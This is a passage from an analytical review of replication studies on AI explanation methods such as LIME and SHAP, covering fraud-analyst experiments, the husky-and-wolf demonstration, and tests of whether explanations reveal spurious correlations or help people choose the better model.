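The new measure accounts for the transaction's size and the kind of mistake. The researchers estimate that approving a legitimate $100 order is worth $400, because a satisfied customer will probably spend another $300 later. Mistakenly declining it loses $80 on average, since the customer may pay another way or come back anyway. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300.

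Suppose 3 of 20 such orders are fraudulent. An analyst who approves everything is right 85% of the time and loses $900 of a possible $6,800, or 13.2%. An analyst who catches all three frauds but declines five legitimate orders is right only 75% of the time, but is better for the business because they lose only $400, or 5.9%.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Average time | Passed to a senior analyst |
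|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 seconds | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 seconds | 2.2% |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 seconds | 2.6% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 seconds | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 seconds | 2.8% |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 seconds | 1.2% |
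| Data, score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 seconds | 1.6% |

None of the explainers significantly changed accuracy or the amount of revenue lost compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, by about 16 and 14 seconds. The analysts made similar decisions when given meaningless control explanations, so they did no better with the real ones.

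### Which conclusions from the fraud study fell?

The clearest reversal was in the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by 5.6 in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the first study's artificial mix of transactions may have hurt the analysts' judgement, because the analysts were used to seeing much less fraud.

The published error rates allow a fairer comparison. If the analysts in the first study had made each kind of mistake at the same rate with only 15% fraud, they would have been right 77.0% of the time with data alone, 72.1% with the score, and between 78.1% and 80.5% with explanations. The figures for data alone and for explanations are close to the second study's results, but the figure for the score is far below the second study's 82.2%.

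The apparent benefit from explanations in the first study, by Jesus and colleagues, probably came from an unusually bad result without them. Jesus and colleagues reported that the benefit wasn't statistically significant, but Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant. The two studies therefore agree more than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest, since neither found a significant gain in accuracy over the score alone.

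TreeInterpreter's speed advantage didn't hold up either. In the second study, LIME had the shortest average time of the three explainers, though the differences weren't significant. LIME's unpopularity didn't last either. In an earlier version of the second paper (2022), the researchers report that analysts felt sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME, 33% with TreeInterpreter, 27% with TreeSHAP and 24% with the score alone. The questions differed between the studies, so this isn't a strict reversal, but LIME's unpopularity in the first study is a poor reason to avoid it.

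Across the studies, the analysts were slowest with data alone, fastest or nearly fastest with the score, and mostly in between with explanations. But the second study's averages include a 600-second penalty for each transaction referred to a senior analyst. The penalty adds about 35 seconds to the average with data alone and 13 seconds with the score, so most of the time saved came from referring fewer transactions. Without it, the analysts would have been about as fast with data alone as with explanations.

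The second study is stronger, but its results on fraud detection are uncertain. The analysts caught 49.3% of fraudulent transactions with the score alone and only 38.4% to 40.5% with the real explainers. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent transactions, so the margin of error on such a difference is about 16 percentage points. The explanations may have made the analysts noticeably worse at catching fraud or made no difference.

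Both studies put the stages in the same order, so practice could have affected the comparison between data, score and explanations. The same three analysts took part in both, so nobody knows whether other analysts would respond the same way. Both studies measured decisions, so they don't show how well anyone understood the model.

### Huskies, wolves and faults nobody mentioned

The best-known evidence that LIME exposes a faulty model comes from a small experiment in the 2016 paper that introduced it. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs. All the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so the classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever a photograph contained snow or a light background.

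Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

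| Answer | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is unlikely to be due to chance, since at least 13 students began to mention snow and at most two stopped. But no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. The classifier's two mistakes were also strong clues, and 12 students had worked out the answer from the photographs alone. Since the students saw only a faulty classifier, the experiment can't show whether LIME's explanations would also have made them suspicious of a good one.

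Colin and colleagues' husky and wolf test is a conceptual replication with better controls and a more demanding task. Three of the six heatmap methods helped participants significantly. This supports the general claim that heatmaps can reveal that a classifier relies on the background, but the test didn't evaluate LIME.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, noted that the original demonstration conflicts with later evidence that practitioners struggle to find such faults. They suspected that it matters whether people know what to look for.

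Researchers trained image networks to rely on a planted signal, which was a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A network counted as faulty if adding the signal to other images made it switch its prediction to the class linked to that signal more than 85% of the time. The researchers then compared heatmaps from faulty and normal networks, but did not test them on people. The heatmaps could reveal a tag or stripes if the image contained them, but were less useful for the blur. Some heatmaps also highlighted the signal when the network didn't rely on it, which could lead a user to reject a sound model.

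If a network relies on a hospital's tag and an X-ray doesn't have one, the heatmap has no tag to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps for such images couldn't conclusively separate faulty networks from normal ones.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant signal. The explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps, the most influential training images, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a network relies on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. A control group saw only predictions.

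None of the explanations helped people detect the problem without a warning. When people were warned, only TCAV helped, and only for visible signals. Recommendations are an indirect measure of detection, since someone could notice a fault and still consider the classifier good enough. But the finding fits the difference between the experiments, as Ribeiro and colleagues asked their students directly how the classifier worked and showed them photographs in which the snow was plainly visible.

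Chen and colleagues planted a less visible fault in their human experiment by replacing missing ages with the average. People found it much less often with LIME than with SHAP, and only slightly more often with LIME than with the predictions alone, which is weak support for the claim that made LIME famous. Before running either explainer, the bank would do well to choose applications that might trigger a suspected fault.

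### Picking the better of two models

Ribeiro and colleagues' second experiment on faulty models has had a closer follow-up. They asked crowdworkers to choose between two classifiers of posts about Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the original posts and the other on a version with many of the misleading words removed. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on real websites (57.3% against 69.0%). People who saw explanations were good at picking the second classifier, and LIME worked better than a simpler method that removes words until the prediction changes. The experiment did not include a group that saw random explanations.

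*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* reports a conceptual replication with 796 people that used SHAP in place of LIME and included a random control. Participants compared two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York. One was trained on New York listings, and the other was less accurate because it was trained on Los Angeles listings. Every explanation used the same style of bar chart.

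When the models used 19 numeric features, people picked the better model 52.6% of the time with SHAP and 49.5% with random bars. When the models also used eight features that were often empty or zero, the figures rose to 69.5% and 60.2%. People may have reached 60.2% with random bars because the screen also showed each model's prediction error. Someone who always chose the model with the smaller error would have been right on five of the ten questions in the first version and six in the second.

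SHAP's lead of 9.3 points in the second version is probably real, since each group gave about 1,000 answers. The lead of 3.1 points in the first version could easily be due to chance. The researchers' conclusion that explanations had marginal value seems fair, and it fits Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's finding that people couldn't spot the weaker review classifier with LIME or any other explainer. Explanations seem to help people spot the worse model when it relies on something a lay person can recognise as odd, like the word "Posting", but much less when it is just somewhat worse.

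### Five claims and their later tests

Literature reviews can't settle whether particular findings replicate. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites Rong and colleagues' survey of 97 user studies as evidence that results on trust, usability, understanding and joint performance are often inconsistent. But those studies used different explainers, tasks and participants. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, adds that researchers measure effects differently even when their goals are similar. Two studies can therefore disagree without either being wrong, so following one claim at a time is more informative.

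| Claim | First study | Other tests | Type of replication | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations expose a planted bias | Ribeiro and colleagues | Colin and colleagues found a benefit; Adebayo and colleagues found none without a warning; Chen and colleagues found a clear benefit only from SHAP | Conceptual | Holds for visible faults in the examples shown, but not for hidden faults in general |
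| LIME helps people predict a model of tabular data | Hase and Bansal | Chen and colleagues and Bin Rawshan and colleagues found related benefits | Conceptual | Probably true, but the size of the benefit is uncertain |
| LIME's evidence best signals a text's class | Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni | A second dataset in the same experiment | None | LIME clearly beat LRP and DeepLIFT, but its lead over Grad-CAM-Text is unconfirmed |
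| Heatmaps don't help with errors between similar classes | Colin and colleagues | Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen found no benefit on dog breeds | Conceptual | Plausible, from two different tasks |
| Ratings don't track understanding | Hase and Bansal | Baer and colleagues found at most a moderate link; Amarasinghe and colleagues found a similar gap for decisions | Conceptual | The best supported of the five |

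Two experiments support the tabular claim, but neither is a close match. Chen and colleagues' furniture test asked only about the direction of a change, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues found a general benefit that covers both LIME and SHAP. Jalali and colleagues' comparison of LIME with SHAP can't test the claim because all participants saw explanations. The SimEvals agents agreed with Hase and Bansal's result, but this isn't a replication because no new people took the test.

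A direct replication of Hase and Bansal's income test would probably find a benefit smaller than the published 11 points. With so few participants, their estimate had to exceed about 9 points to be significant. If LIME's true benefit were 5 points, the experiment could have reached significance only by overestimating it. A team that planned its replication around the published figure might recruit too few people and wrongly conclude that LIME doesn't help.

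The claim about text rests on a single experiment. It used different participants for each of its two datasets, so the result is somewhat less likely to be due to chance. But both datasets were tested with the same type of network and the same display, so the experiment can't show whether the ranking would hold with a different network type or display.

Using different tasks, Colin and colleagues (in their fox test) and Nguyen and colleagues (in their dog-breed test) both found that heatmaps did not help users with networks' mistakes between similar classes. This finding does not extend to similar classes in general, because some heatmaps did help with the leaf classifier.

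The gap between ratings and performance has appeared among students, crowdworkers and professionals. In the second fraud study, explanations made the analysts more confident, but the analysts passed on no fewer transactions and made no better decisions. They rated the control explanations much lower, so they could tell something was wrong with them, but their decisions were about the same. The weak to moderate link that Baer and colleagues found for fully correct heatmaps is a partial exception.

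People's success at predicting a model's outputs may be no better than their ratings of explanations at showing whether the explanations will improve decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) tested this with a simulated AI that recognised food in photographs. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues' summary, neither measure predicted how much the explanations would help with a real task. If that holds for loans, TreeSHAP could give the bank's officers a better understanding of the classifier than LIME does without improving their decisions.
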